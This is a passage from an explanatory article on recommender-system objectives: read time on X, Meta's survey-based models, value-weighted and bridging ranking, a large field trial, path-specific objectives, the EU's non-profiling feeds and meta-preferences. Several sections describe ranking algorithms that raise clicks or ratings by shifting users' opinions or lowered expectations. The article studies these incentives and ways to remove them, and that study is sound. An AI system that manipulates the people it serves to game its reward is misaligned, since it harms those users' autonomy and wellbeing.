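The joke scores best on being read to the end, but the explanation easily beats it on viewing time. If the gathering stage mostly finds posts that people finish, the explanation may never reach the ranker. The story does well at both stages, so combining them could reward writers for withholding the point.

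The change might reduce the incentive to provoke replies, but only if X also gives replies less weight. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that the announcement doesn't establish that X is removing any existing signal, or that all users have the new models. X also hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives the new predictions. Ranking by viewing time could even show infuriating posts to people who never argue, since someone can read a long quarrel to the end without replying.

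Musk shared a chart of the seconds people spend on X and claimed the total was growing exponentially. Tom's Guide points out that nobody has independently verified the figures and that they don't isolate the effect of the new models.

### Surveys that train a model

Asking people about a video gets closer to what they value, but a service can ask about only a tiny fraction of the videos it shows. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the task as learning from a dense record of each user's behaviour and a sparse set of their questionnaire answers. The ranker has to use the behaviour data while staying aligned with the answers.

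A platform can train a small model to predict users' survey answers from the main ranker's estimates of how likely they are to finish, like or share each video. Suppose two videos both have an 80% chance of being watched to the end, but one has a 10% chance of a like and the other 1%. If survey respondents tend to rate videos like the first highly and videos like the second badly, the small model learns to score them differently. If only one view in 10,000 brings an answer, the model can then predict answers for the other 9,999.

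What an algorithm learns from one kind of video may not apply to another. Someone who finishes a comedy clip probably enjoyed it, but someone who finishes a report about an earthquake may not have. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found that the same survey model performed differently on different types of content. It also shows that predicting survey answers isn't new. A 2019 paper described how YouTube did this with a neural network, and by 2021 Facebook had written about models that predicted whether people would call a post "worth your time".

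Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Its engineers reduce each answer to yes or no and weight the answers to correct for differences in who is asked and who responds. They then train a small model whose inputs are the main ranker's predictions and features of the user and the video.

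Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. That seems to combine two different measures from Meta's post, the old rules' precision and the new model's accuracy. Meta's own comparison is this:

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
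| Recall: real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

All of these figures measure how well Meta can predict survey answers. None of them is the share of videos in people's feeds that match their interests. That share among the surveyed videos, m, follows from the table, if Meta calculated all three measures on the same answers:

1 − accuracy = m × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

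Both columns give an m of about 39%, so a program that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is a real improvement, but from a very low starting point.

Meta also ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. It reports that high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. It also says people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. However, the survey score is only one input to the final ranking, where it gives some videos a modest boost and demotes others. Meta says every deployed use of the score improved retention, so a version that made people happier but less likely to return might not have passed the same tests.

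The wording of the question matters too. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests very well. A question about interests may also encourage repetition, since a video on an unfamiliar subject has no existing interest to match. And it doesn't measure when or how often people want to watch. Other questions have different side effects. Milli and colleagues' feed based on stated preferences reduced anger mainly by showing people less from the other side.

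### Ranking by values people choose

A feed can also rank posts by standards that people set in advance. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's ranking score was the weighted sum of its value scores, so a post can't rank higher just because a user is likely to reply to it.

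As noted earlier, the order of these feeds was unrelated to that of people's engagement feeds, but this doesn't show whether users got what they had asked for. To test that, the researchers showed participants two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, so guessing would have identified the right one 50% of the time. When the ranking used one value that mattered to the participant, people identified the right feed in 76% of trials. In a second experiment, where people set the weights themselves, the figure was 73% for those who changed one weight and 62% for those who changed more. The controls therefore work, but combinations of values are harder to recognise.

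Because the score adds values together, it can favour a post that mentions several over one that expresses a single value strongly. If a user gives caring, equality and tolerance a weight of 1 each, a post that mentions all three moderately scores 9 (3 + 3 + 3), while one that expresses great care for a sick friend scores 6. A funny post that expresses none of them scores zero. Creators who knew this could fill their posts with mentions of these values, much as they now add engagement bait.

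X's algorithm had chosen all the posts before the experiment reordered them, so the selection still reflected the old target. Participants compared feeds instead of using them for weeks, so the study can't show how much value ranking would reduce engagement. If a company inferred the weights from behaviour, which the paper mentions as an option, the feedback loop would return.

### Approval across political divides

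Another approach is to reward political posts that people on both sides value. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would approve of post A, while 40% of each would approve of post B. With equal numbers of readers from each party, ranking by average approval puts A first, by 45% to 40%, but ranking by approval in whichever party likes the post less puts B first, by 40% to 10%.

This also removes the reward for making users more partisan. In the earlier example of engagement ranking, the platform gained 40 clicks per hundred posts by turning a balanced user into a partisan one. Under the lower-figure rule, political posts are less likely to score well when users are more partisan. A long-horizon algorithm would instead gain by bringing both parties round to the same opinions, which users might not want either.

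*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field trial of such ideas. The researchers used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives.

The alternative called Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". People who received it spent significantly less time on X, but it had no statistically significant effect on polarisation or on time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

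Two other alternatives did reduce polarisation significantly. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage. The other added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. They lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Promoting compassion, reasoning and similar qualities without demoting anything had no significant effect, but the trial was too small to tell the alternatives apart reliably.

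The index fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* states that the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and with a feed of posts that challenged political stereotypes.

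The evidence that polarisation fell is only modestly convincing. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% significance threshold. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could achieve more, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and creators had no reason to adapt to it. That's plausible, though creators might adapt by learning to write what the classifier scores highly. Members of the team are now building feeds of this kind for users of the social network Bluesky, which could test both possibilities.

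### Path-specific objectives

These targets all change what counts as a good response. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead keeps the reward but excludes gains that come from changing the user's opinions. The paper treats opinions as a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that it's hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.

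An ordinary long-horizon algorithm chooses the action a that maximises

reward(a, opinions after a)

The path-specific version maximises

reward(a, opinions after a default action)

The default could be a recommendation by a trusted policy. Simpler versions use a rule for how opinions normally change, or freeze opinions as they are now. In the thirty-post example of user tampering, starting with seven opposed posts increased total clicks because each one made the user click more on matching posts, and freezing opinions removes that gain.

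| Plan | Clicks, counted normally | Clicks, with opinions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Only matching posts | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Seven opposed posts first | 17.95 | 9.90 |

With opinions frozen, the user counts as clicking on 40% of matching posts and 10% of opposed ones throughout, so training no longer favours starting with the opposed ones. The platform loses the six extra clicks it would have earned that way. This method removes the incentive to change opinions without penalising the algorithm when they change, unlike the penalties on preference shift that Carroll and colleagues tested. If the user becomes more partisan for some other reason, the algorithm will still adjust its recommendations.

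Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But it didn't stop the drift, because in that simulation even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster.

The method is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. An algorithm with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show that user the content. The shift in opinions on X may well have happened this way, and if so, a path-specific objective would have done little to prevent it.

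A company would also need to forecast what each user's opinions would have been under the default. Experiments alone can't identify the effect beyond a single step, so the forecast has to rely on assumptions about how people change. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, where they knew the rules.

### Feeds without profiling in the EU

Users in the EU can avoid much of this personalisation because Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Without it, a feed can't pick out the betting video for the person trying to give up gambling, or send a post to the readers most likely to attack it.

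Which effects remain depends on what replaces the algorithm. A list of popular videos can still be full of clickbait, and in the Netflix model, showing everyone the most popular titles made viewing much more concentrated. A chronological feed of followed accounts can preserve the old algorithm's influence, because people may have found those accounts through it.

Little public information seems to exist on how many Europeans use the option. The best hint in the studies of X is that 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used the chronological feed, but they were American volunteers. The law doesn't require platforms to make the option the default, and Meta's 2020 experiments, in which chronological feeds greatly reduced use of its platforms, suggest that companies have little commercial reason to promote it.

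### Asking people how they want to change

Viewing time, survey answers and approval all depend on the user as well as the item, so an algorithm can raise any of them by changing the user. Suppose someone's rating is the quality of a video minus the quality she has come to expect. If she expects 6, a video of quality 7 gets a rating of 1. After a week of videos of quality 3, she expects 3, and the same video gets a 4. An algorithm trained to maximise ratings over the long term could learn to show people poor videos first so that they rate later ones more highly.

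A language model's judgement of a post avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the reader reacts. But if the company then uses A/B tests of retention to decide whether to keep the new ranking, users' reactions count again.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think that targets and causal diagrams can't solve preference manipulation alone, because some changes in taste are welcome and only the user can say which. They therefore want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so an algorithm that protected his present tastes would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose.

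People also care about how their tastes change. They may be glad to acquire a taste through study but resent acquiring it through a feed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone and get their consent before showing it, a little like the warnings in film ratings. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred. A person who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether this was a real interest or an anomaly.

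A service that shows people 400 videos a day couldn't practically ask before each one whether they want the change it might cause, and the effect of a single video is usually too small to predict. It could more practically ask now and then about broad changes, such as whether someone wants to become more interested in politics or less drawn to short clips. The service would still need to forecast how its feed changes people, and it could use the same forecast to manipulate them.

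Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender that had to respect meta-preferences could try to change those instead. They expect this to be harder, because meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, but they say nobody knows how much harder. Someone who has gradually come to think that three hours of clips is a good way to spend an evening would consent to more of them, and their consent wouldn't show whether the feed had helped form that opinion.
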